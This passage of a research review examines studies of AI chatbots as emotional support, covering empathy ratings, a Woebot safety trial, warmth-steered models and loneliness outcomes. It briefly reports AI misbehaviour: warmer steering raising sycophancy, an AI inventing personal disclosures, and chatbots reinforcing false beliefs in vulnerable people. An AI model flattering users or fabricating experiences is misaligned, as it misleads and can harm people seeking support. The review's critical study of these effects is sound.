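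The table shows how far each group's average rating fell below the average for people who chose AI and got it. The first three ratings run from 1 to 7. The satisfaction figure for people who wanted a human but got AI was calculated from the other published differences.

| Wanted | Got | People | Satisfaction | Enjoyment | Wish to continue | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 358 | (baseline) | (baseline) | (baseline) | (baseline) |
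| AI | Human | 258 | −1.22 | −1.09 | −1.15 | −0.72 |
| Human | AI | 171 | −0.78 | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Human | Human | 157 | −1.30 | −1.09 | −1.00 | −0.78 |

Among people who wanted AI, the AI was rated clearly higher than the human listeners, with a d of about 0.5 for empathy and 0.75 for satisfaction (converted from the test statistics). Among people who wanted a human, ratings of the AI and the human listeners did not differ significantly on empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue. The AI was still rated 0.52 points higher on satisfaction (d of about 0.3), so the "only" in the paper's title is slightly too strong. But the main claim has better support than the one about Vincent, because Shi and colleagues directly tested whether the AI's advantage depended on what people had wanted, and found that it did on all four ratings.

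It's less clear that choosing made the difference. The researchers randomised the listener but not the preference, and people who choose an AI may simply like AI more. People who wanted a human and got one were no happier with the conversation than people who wanted AI and got a human, which suggests that getting one's wish doesn't generally make a conversation more enjoyable. However, the high hopes of those who wanted a human complicate this comparison, as they rated the support they received 0.69 points below what they had expected. The AI seems to have behaved the same way towards everyone, since a language model rated its replies equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted an AI.

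Shi and colleagues excluded people whose partner dropped out, who had technical problems, or whose conversation had fewer than three messages from either side. This removed about 23% of the people in the human condition and 11% in the AI condition. Many of the excluded conversations were probably bad ones, so leaving them out may have made the human listeners look better than they were. The results hardly changed when the researchers added back everyone who had talked with their assigned partner.

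### Whom people wanted next time

After the conversation, participants said whether they would prefer an AI or a human stranger for their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human (an odds ratio of about 2.8). The effect appeared both in people who had initially wanted an AI and in those who had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again.

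People who talked to the AI were more likely to want AI afterwards than people who talked to a human, but most of the change appears to have been in the human group. The share who wanted AI rose from 68% to 70% among those who talked to the AI and fell from 62% to 46% among those who talked to a human. This before-and-after comparison is rough because the wording of the question changed a little and every group had a conversation. Still, five minutes with an untrained stranger seems to have made quite a few people more open to talking to strangers, even though they rated the conversation no better than an AI's and often worse.

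Fear of judgment may explain this. People found their human listener much less judgmental than they had expected (a change of 1.23 points on a seven-point scale, d = 1.02), but their opinion of the human's emotional support didn't improve. People who talked to the AI raised their opinion of its support by 1.07 points (d = 0.91). They also found it less judgmental than they had expected, but by a smaller margin.

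Participants gave all these answers minutes after one conversation, so a fourth study by the same team, which followed ChatGPT users for 28 days, is a better test of whether preferences shift.

### Hiding or revealing who wrote the reply

Participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments always knew whether they were talking to an AI, unlike those in most earlier comparisons. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Desmond Ong and colleagues, pooled studies of short supportive messages and, according to Shi and colleagues, found an advantage for AI of d = 0.55. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* found a larger advantage, 0.87, across 13 studies that compared ChatGPT's answers with those of health professionals. However, the people rating empathy in those 13 studies were stand-ins for the patients, and they saw only text, which leaves out much of what a good doctor or nurse does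 to comfort someone.

AI replies get high ratings partly because language models are good at the basic moves of reflective listening. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues compared 3,265 AI replies with 1,290 human ones. The AI replies mostly followed the same popular template, built from tactics such as validating the person's feelings and paraphrasing what they said. Developers can also prompt a model to listen this way. The prompt in *A Robot That Listens* (2025) instructed GPT-4o to paraphrase, reflect feelings, refrain from judgment and ask no questions. A formula can work very well in a single reply but may become tiresome over many, as users of the reflecting chatbot in Kumar and colleagues' study complained.

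How AI replies compare also depends heavily on the quality of the human replies. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine situations such as a father's sudden death, then choose a reply from a deck marked "human" or one marked "AI". The labels were truthful. When undergraduate research assistants had written the human replies, students rated the AI replies as more empathic by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. In the next study, the human replies came from crisis responders or from members of the public whose writing had scored highly, and the gap shrank to 0.18 points. The situations also differed, so better writing may not explain all of the change. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that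 outside readers preferred AI replies even to those of crisis responders.

Despite their ratings, people in Wenger and colleagues' first three studies picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time, but most of Shi and colleagues' participants picked AI. Shi and colleagues suggest that people worry more about being judged when they expect a conversation than when they expect a single reply.

BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) describes nine experiments, with over 6,000 people, that kept the wording of replies the same and changed only the stated author. An AI wrote every reply, and people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The paper on these experiments, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), reports that even a suspicion that AI had helped the supposed human lowered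 the ratings.

The penalty for an AI label is usually modest. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, advice labelled as human scored higher on empathy than the same advice labelled as AI (d = 0.27). Some studies found no penalty, including *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026). Subtracting 0.27 from the 0.55 advantage would leave an AI that people knew to be an AI nearly 0.3 ahead of an average human writer, but this is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different settings.

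In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students answer increasingly personal questions and read a partner's answers, which the researchers had prepared in advance. The researchers varied whether a human or an AI had written the answers, and which of the two the students were told had written them. When all the students believed the partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real humans after personal questions (4.48 against 3.85 on a nine-step scale). The AI's answers contained more self-disclosure, which the researchers think explains the difference. But the AI was playing fictional students, so the personal details were invented, and a wellbeing app that told its users such stories would be deceiving them.

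With the label "AI", average closeness fell from 4.17 to 3.72 and participants wrote shorter answers. The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". That condition remains unproven, because a direct test of whether the AI's advantage depended on the label was not significant (p = 0.155).

Experiments that hide whether a reply came from an AI or a person measure how good the words are. Someone deciding whether to use a chatbot can learn more from experiments that reveal the source, because honest developers have to tell users they're talking to an AI.

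### Two versions of Woebot

The studies above do not show whether a generative chatbot listens better than a rule-based one. Campellone, Flom and colleagues tested this in *Safety and User Experience*, a two-week randomised trial with 160 US adults in autumn 2023. A version of Woebot with generative elements was used by 81 participants, and a rule-based version by 79. Both versions asked about the user's mood and problem, then offered either an exercise in questioning negative thoughts or a gratitude journal.

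| | Generative | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reflected accurately | 98% (286 of 292) | 69% (178 of 258) |
| Bond score on day 3 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond score at the end | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction score | 23.5 | 24 |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |

The accuracy figures are based on users' replies to the program. Woebot summed up the user's problem and asked whether it had understood, and staff counted how often people agreed. They counted answers such as "pretty much" as agreement. Even by this lenient standard, the rule-based version failed almost a third of the time, so the difference is probably real.

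Better reflection didn't noticeably strengthen the bond, the part of the working alliance that the trial measured. Campellone and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to compare the groups reliably. Users may also have had trouble telling the versions apart. In total, 66% of the generative group correctly identified their version, but only 34% of the rule-based group did. If everyone guessed one or the other, about two-thirds of each group thought they had the generative version.

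There were no serious adverse events and none that the researchers attributed to the program. The language model sat behind several safeguards:

- A classifier checked what users typed for signs that they might harm themselves or others. Messages it flagged never reached the language model, and the user was offered a list of helplines.
- Another classifier caught off-topic messages and steered the user back to the exercise.
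- The model's instructions told it not to diagnose, give medical advice or use offensive language.
- Software checked each reply for harmful content and banned words before showing it.

The team reviewed all 2,207 generated replies after the trial and found no violations of its rules, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1 in 700. The rules were fairly narrow. When one user said only that they were hungover, Woebot answered that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The reply passed the review, although it would be a bad thing to tell someone with a drinking problem. The trial excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a current plan or intent, so its results are weak evidence of how the safeguards would work for them.

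Woebot Health paid for the trial, and all 15 authors were its employees. An outside firm, Lindus Health, handled the random assignment, but Woebot's own study team judged whether the replies were safe. The model was an OpenAI system from 2022, so current models may well behave differently. The trial did not report whether anyone's mood or wellbeing improved, and nobody followed up with participants after the two weeks.

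### From feeling heard to lasting change

The experiments on empathy mostly asked people to rate a reply or a conversation immediately afterwards. This is a reasonable way to measure comfort but not recovery, because someone can feel thoroughly understood and be just as miserable a week later. Feeling heard might lead to recovery, for example by helping people open up, but this needs separate evidence.

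Motivational interviewing is the best place to compare AI with a human listener. It is a counselling method that applies reflective listening to a particular problem. The counsellor asks open questions and reflects the answers back, so that a person who is unsure about changing voices their own reasons for it. Researchers can later check whether the person has changed.

In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot*, Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) had 106 smokers talk to a GPT-4o chatbot called MIBot, typically for about 19 minutes. The smokers' confidence that they could quit averaged 2.8 out of 10 before the conversation, 4.6 just after it and 4.5 a week later. The importance they gave to quitting rose by 0.5 points over the week. Their readiness to quit rose by 0.3 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.22).

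The week-long gain in confidence is encouraging, but the study had no control group. The researchers also selected mainly people with low confidence, whose scores would tend to rise somewhat anyway. Ali and colleagues plan a randomised trial against a simpler digital program.

An automated check found that 98% of statements by MIBot, a chatbot for smokers, were consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in a set of good human sessions. Yet smokers gave it an average empathy rating of 42 out of 50, while patients in an earlier study gave nurses 46. The chatbot scored poorly on showing interest in the smoker "as a whole person". The ratings came from different people in different settings, but they suggest that the advantage AI has shown in studies of single written replies may not hold over a whole conversation.

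*New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey and colleagues, 2025) found 15 studies of AI systems that used motivational interviewing, of which only three were randomised. All three involved smokers and compared one chatbot with another, which was either neutral or confrontational, on measures such as engagement, alliance and the intention to quit. These trials therefore don't show whether a chatbot works better than a human listener, or even a leaflet. Of all 15 studies, only three reported substantial changes in behaviour.

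*Bloom* (2025) offers a hint that people can feel more cared for without changing more. It compared a physical-activity app with and without a language model over 28 days. At the end, users with the language model gave a higher average rating for feeling that their wellbeing was cared for (3.85 out of 5, against 3.25). But their average score for perceived obstacles to being active hardly changed, from 2.51 on the first day to 2.53 on the last. Among users without the language model, that score improved slightly, falling from 2.92 to 2.60.

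## A month of daily conversation with AI: attachment and wellbeing

People may feel differently about a friendly chatbot after repeated conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how strongly the AI encouraged friendship. The friendlier versions left people somewhat more attached to the AI but no better off.

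The AI Security Institute's figure that a third of UK adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year comes from the same 2,028 people. Most of those users used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps, so it was realistic for the trial to use a general model.

### Setting the warmth of a model

Kirk and colleagues varied how "relationship-seeking" the AI was. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, shows emotion, talks about itself, claims experiences it can't have had and takes a personal interest in the user. At the other end of their scale, the AI is formal and impersonal.

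The researchers could have told a model to be friendly or distant, but users can often undo such instructions by asking for a different manner. So they changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer before it picks the next word. The researchers assembled about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a friendly reply with a distant one. They used these to train one more list of numbers, called a steering vector, until adding it at a middle layer made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely:

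new numbers = old numbers + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model. At +1 they add all of it, at +0.5 they add half, and at 0 they add none, so the model behaves as usual. At −1 they subtract the whole vector. If a user mentioned a bad day at work, the model might claim at +1 to have had days like that too, while at −1 it might offer a short list of options.

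In a pilot study with 297 people, ratings of the model's warmth rose steadily with the steering strength, λ, while its replies stayed coherent. The steering was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a different manner, the steered model's score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only written instructions.

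Increasing the model's warmth also made it more sycophantic, or more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. On the researchers' test, sycophancy rose from 37% at a warmth setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than they used in the trial. Some of the effects attributed to warmth below may therefore come from the model agreeing with people.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings of the dial (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1). They also randomised two other things:

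- **Topic:** Half the participants talked about their own wellbeing, including health, careers and relationships. The other half debated UK policy with the AI, which argued in favour of each proposal.
- **Memory:** For half the participants, the AI received summaries of their earlier conversations. For the rest, it started afresh every day.

Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 stayed to the end, and dropout did not differ between the groups. In a second study, another 1,506 people had a single session, and 86.5% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

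### Liking fades, attachment doesn't

The main comparison is between the two warm settings together and the two cold ones. It leaves out the unsteered model because users could change its style through conversation, so the results don't show how a warm AI differs from an ordinary one.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, at least as much because people came to find the cold models more engaging as because they tired of the warm ones. Ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points per session, while ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month.

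The next table gives average differences on 100-point scales over the month. The figures for future companionship come from the end of the trial.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.40 | +0.55 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.44 | +2.08 |
| Helpful | +0.22 (not significant) | −4.34 |
| Feeling understood by the AI and connected to it | +10.34 | +3.52 |
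| Reliance on the AI | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.83 | +7.50 |

The researchers measured attachment mainly by separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People with a warm model scored 6.04 points higher than those with a cold one. Sadness also rose in every group over the month, by about 1.9 points a week, and it rose faster with warmer models (p = 0.045).

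Most of this rise came in the final week, when the study was about to end. Part of it may have been sadness at losing a paid routine that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed. That can't explain the difference between warm and cold models, since everyone was losing the same routine, but it makes the growth over time less convincing than the average gap. Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with warmer models, whereas one would expect it to rise in a deepening friendship.

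The reliance scores measure both whether people wished to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Someone who spent the week debating policy had received little advice to act on, so the 8.61-point effect of emotional topics may mostly reflect how much advice people received. This would not explain the 2.71-point effect of warmth, but that effect is small and only just significant (p = 0.042).

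Participants could easily tell whether the AI remembered them, but memory had no effect on how much they liked it and made it seem only slightly more like a friend. Even when the models had no memory, participants thought the warm ones remembered more than the cold ones, so a friendly manner seems to make people feel known.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking setting of +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel around robots that look almost human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking and estimated that the median 2025 model was at about +0.28. Ordinary assistants may therefore have been approaching the most attractive setting, although another language model, rather than users, assigned the scores.

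The study's one test of people's answers against their behaviour only partly supported the questionnaire results. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned nothing, yet 44% did it, and they had also reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 points against 35.9). But people with warm models weren't significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones (p = 0.387). Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth, but were also more frequent at the coldest setting, where 15.8% of those who said goodbye felt worse about the AI afterwards.

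### "Wanting" without "liking"

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking" something (enjoying it) from "wanting" it (feeling driven to get more). The two usually go together, but in a serious addiction a person can crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. Emotional dependence on an AI would be a milder version of this, in which people want more contact than their enjoyment or benefit would justify.

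Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in individuals. They estimated whether each participant's liking (ratings of "engaging" and "likeable") and wanting (separation distress) rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers interpret the 23.0% as showing signals of dependency. This figure covers everyone in the trial, including people who used cold models and people who discussed politics. It also depends only on the direction of each change, so it would include a person whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point.

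The share of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell doesn't seem alarming in itself. Wanting rose in 68.2% of participants and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% (0.682 × 0.411) would show both by chance. The actual share was lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

The comparison between groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

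number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

There was about one extra case for every 23 people who used a warm model rather than a cold one, or about 4 per 100. This 23 is a separate result from the 23%. Judging from the published odds ratio, about 25 people in 100 showed the pattern with a warm model and 21 with a cold one. Emotional topics had a similar effect. Among people who had both a warm model and emotional topics, there was about one extra case for every 11 people, or about 9 per 100, compared with people who had neither.

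The p-values were 0.025 for warmth, 0.015 for topic and 0.002 for the combination. All three come from one-sided tests, so the first two results would be weaker by the usual two-sided standard. The word "harm" also overstates the evidence, because a "case" is a pair of trends in questionnaire answers. Since liking fell with warm models and rose with cold ones, more people with warm models would be in the bottom row of the table, however their wanting changed.

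### Wellbeing after four weeks

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The trial was large enough to rule out even what researchers conventionally call a small effect, at least on average and within a month. People with warm models felt slightly better straight after a conversation, but this advantage faded over the weeks.

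After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11). On a wellbeing scale with a standard deviation of 8 points, that is about half a point, too little for anyone to notice in themselves. The result is still surprising because the first group was discussing their own problems with an AI that was supposed to help.

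To find out whether emotional conversations were harmful or just less helpful than political ones, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with the people who had only one session. Emotional health was about the same after a month of emotional conversations (0.01 standard deviations higher) and somewhat better after a month of political ones (0.09 higher). They suggest that people could have spent the time in emotional conversations on something more beneficial.

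That is a reasonable guess, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. People who signed up for a month of daily sessions may have differed from those who signed up for a single session, and any regular paid activity may improve people's mood a little. The published confidence interval for the political group, 0.08 to 0.25, also isn't centred on the estimate of 0.09, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. If the gain from political conversations is real, the abstract's claim that four weeks of AI use brought "no discernible benefit" is too broad.

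Daily questions about their troubles might also make people notice them more, whoever is asking. The trial had no group that talked to a person or wrote in a diary, so it can't show whether the AI contributed.

These results are compatible with the benefits of programs such as Flourish and Kai, which taught people exercises and encouraged their use. Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model that Meta released in 2024, and they stress that their findings concern general AI used for support, not AI trained for therapy. Even a general model might do better with different instructions. In the much smaller trial by Kuta and colleagues, depressive symptoms fell more among people who used ordinary ChatGPT as a therapist than among people who only filled in surveys.

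### The 28-day trial with ChatGPT

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran a similar trial, in which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the effects on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics (such as what they felt grateful for), non-personal topics (such as whether remote work is productive) or anything they chose.

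None of these assignments had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. OpenAI and MIT's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (March 2025), an earlier account of the trial, reported that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence at moderate levels of use, and that voice seemed helpful in small amounts and unhelpful in large ones. The later version of the paper no longer supports these claims, although people still repeat them.

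In every group, participants who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. But they chose how much more to use it, so heavy use might make people lonely, lonely people might use it heavily, or something else, such as a break-up, might cause both. Fang made this point to a reporter in *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*, noting that the trial had no group without a chatbot. People who trusted ChatGPT more or found it more socially attractive were also more dependent on it and had more problematic use, but the cause is unclear there too.

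Longer studies suggest that chatbot use and loneliness may each affect the other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they later reported more emotional isolation on a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, less connected people later increased their use. Because the direction of the effect depends on the measure, neither direction is well established.

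The null results for the assigned groups have limits too. Each of the nine combinations of voice and topic had only about 110 people. The analysis left out more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because they missed daily tasks or surveys, and some because they used ChatGPT too little. Those left out may well include people who found the conversations unpleasant.

### Whom people want to talk to

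In 2026, Shi and colleagues used the same trial to study a different question. Before and after the 28 days, participants had said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk to about personal issues. They could choose both.

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a human: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
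| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

A month of personal conversations with an AI made people more willing to take personal matters to an AI and less willing to take them to a human, though most still preferred a human at the end. Both changes were significantly larger than in the group that had non-personal conversations. Among people who could choose their own topics, only the increase in willingness to talk to an AI was significantly larger than in the non-personal group. These results are better evidence than the shift measured after five minutes with a stranger or an AI, because the changes developed over a month and "a human" could mean a friend.

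At the start, the share of people willing to choose AI was 11 percentage points higher in the personal group than in the non-personal group, a gap that chance would rarely produce with around 330 people in each. Leaving out so many participants may have caused it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, which helps, but the imbalance still makes the comparison somewhat less trustworthy than an ordinary randomised one.

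It's also unclear why people's preferences changed. Preferences shifted most in people who talked about their problems and whose AI often validated their feelings, but these people may have been coming to prefer AI anyway. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the personal group and about 10% in the free-choice group, yet the shift towards AI was nearly as large in the free-choice group. Perhaps a few emotional conversations are enough, or perhaps people found that ChatGPT was good at whatever they asked it to do.

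The assigned topic had no significant effect on dependence in this trial, so a change in preference isn't by itself a sign of dependence. Someone who finds that a chatbot gives sensible advice about a difficult boss has a good reason to ask it again. Nobody checked whom participants turned to afterwards.

### Problematic use a year later

A month is too short to show whether a habit becomes a problem. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 US adults a year after they took part in a different experiment, in the summer of 2024. In that experiment, some participants used ChatGPT or another assistant for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the AI, but neither group became more dependent.

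A year later, the two groups did not differ reliably on any outcome tested, including loneliness and problematic use. Five weeks of assigned emotional use does not seem to have started a lasting habit, but a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

Suh and colleagues define problematic use as use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. It was uncommon, with an average score of 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5 and only seven people above the midpoint. The people who didn't return for the follow-up had been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental health condition, so problematic use may have been more common than this.

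People who had been more motivated to use AI at the end of the 2024 experiment scored higher on problematic use a year later, by 0.37 points for each standard deviation of overall motivation. The link held for people who wanted company or escape and, more weakly, for people who wanted to learn or get things done. Loneliness, impulsivity and mental health at the start did not predict problematic use, but older participants reported more of it.

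The researchers mainly conclude that what people use AI for matters more than how often they use it. Using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties statistically accounted for about 60% of the link between motivation and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 18%.

This is partly circular, because the questionnaire on problematic use is based on one that covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety, which is close to using it to manage feelings. People who do so would score higher on both measures even if it caused them no trouble. The researchers also measured both at the same time and had no earlier measurement of problematic use. Some participants may already have had the problem in 2024, and their motivation would then be part of the problem rather than a warning sign.

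### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Researchers disagree about whether anyone is addicted to chatbots, partly because they measure different things under the same name. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 studies, many of which use "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. One 2025 paper treats AI dependency as a recognised form of behavioural addiction, while another from that year describes dependence as generally less severe than addiction. Nearly all 37 studies relied on surveys, mostly one-off, and more than half included only university students.

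According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, some questionnaires apply symptoms of addiction to chatbot use in a way that may mix emotional dependence with practical dependence. For example, a programmer who would struggle to work without AI could score highly without feeling emotionally attached to it. Others measure emotional closeness but not signs of dependence.

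Definitions of addiction usually include losing control over use, needing more for the same effect, feeling distress without it and continuing despite harm. The evidence on each of these is thin:

- **Loss of control:** Kirk and colleagues scheduled and paid for every conversation, so participants had no opportunity to overuse the AI. Suh and colleagues left out the question about failed attempts to cut down, because another of their questionnaires covered similar ground.
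- **Needing more:** In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmest setting was less appealing than the moderate one. They point out that larger doses usually deepen an addiction.
- **Distress without it:** When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, users described grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens these reactions to withdrawal, while accepting that they may not amount to a diagnosis. But *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* notes that distress may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support. People also grieve when a friend moves away.
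- **Harm:** Wellbeing did not fall on average in Kirk and colleagues' trial, and the worse outcomes of heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial could have come before the heavy use.

On this evidence, "addiction" is too strong a word for what most users experience. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of people who lost an AI companion or saw it changed, likewise concludes that the available studies don't establish that emotional dependency on these companions is a clinical disorder. Suh and colleagues cite a critique whose title says people are not becoming "AIholic". It argues against treating heavy ChatGPT use as an illness without clear evidence of lost control, distress and damage to daily life.

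None of this rules out serious problems in a minority of users. OpenAI's analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions found that emotional engagement was rare overall and concentrated in a small group, even among the heaviest users of its voice mode, so population averages could easily miss what happens to that group. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026), the psychiatrist Tamás Treuer and the psychologist Adrienne Incze argue for an addiction framework because of such cases. They draw on early clinical observations that intensive chatbot use may reinforce false beliefs in vulnerable people and, rarely, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Shen (2026), who studied users' own accounts of chatbot addiction, thinks researchers shouldn't turn everyday behaviour into a disorder but also worries about real problems going undiagnosed.

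## Effects on contact with other people

People can grow fond of a chatbot and still see their friends as much as before. A chatbot displaces human contact only if it takes up time, attention or requests for help that would otherwise have gone to other people. The month-long trials couldn't show much about this because everyone in them talked to an AI. In the ChatGPT trial, people who had personal conversations with it became less willing to take personal matters to a human, but nobody recorded whether they confided in people less often.

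### A chatbot or a fellow student

Displacement would matter less if a chatbot relieved loneliness as well as a person does. Li (2025), in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, tested this with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some of them texted every day with a randomly chosen fellow first-year, some texted with a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, with instructions to listen actively, show empathy and be a supportive friend. The students filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale before starting and on day 15.

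Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Converting these percentages to an effect size (d) would require the spread of the scores. With about 99 students in each group, a simple comparison would need a d of roughly 0.28 to reach significance, or somewhat less after adjustment for starting scores. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that students who texted a peer also ended up less lonely than those who kept a journal, so the result doesn't rest only on a significant change within one group.

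Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but these small improvements did not lead to less loneliness two weeks later. A lack of empathy does not explain this result, because Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the peers' messages did.

The students, however, expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a peer. Li suggests in UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend, or invite someone to a study group. A third of the students who texted a peer exchanged contact details at the end, while very few of Sam's users kept chatting.

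The comparison somewhat favored the peer group, because its students met briefly face to face before they began texting, which may have made friendship seem possible from the start. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) raises this objection and adds that it's unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. De Freitas owns shares in the company that makes Flourish, but both objections are reasonable.

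The meeting is probably the more serious of these problems. Memory made little difference to how people saw the AI in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so Sam's poor memory may have had little effect. Pairing students who had never met would show how much the meeting mattered.

The setting also favoured the peers. New students are surrounded by other people who want to make friends, and most of those in the study weren't very lonely to begin with. The results may be different for someone who is housebound.

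### Adding AI conversations to people's days

Li's experiment compared two kinds of company, but displacement concerns the rest of a person's social life. The most direct test so far comes from France. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual.

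The researchers had set out two opposing predictions in a plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026). Talking to an AI might improve people's relationships by helping them put their worries into words and cope better, or it might encourage them to dwell on their problems and become a convenient alternative to company. The researchers asked people about their feelings and behaviour, including how many lunches and dinners they had eaten alone in the past week and how often they had met friends or relatives from outside the household.

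The results fit the pessimistic predictions. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that, among 12,365 participants, those who had the AI conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family in person. Yet they found the conversations pleasant. Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

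The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and in an experiment this large even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. The researchers planned for about 4,000 people per group at the end of the experiment, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. On a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, that would be 0.12 points.

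The AI may not have caused all of this effect. As in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, no group kept a diary, so thinking about one's troubles every day might have done the same. The researchers also assigned the conversations to people who might never have sought them out, and people who choose to confide in an AI may get more from it.

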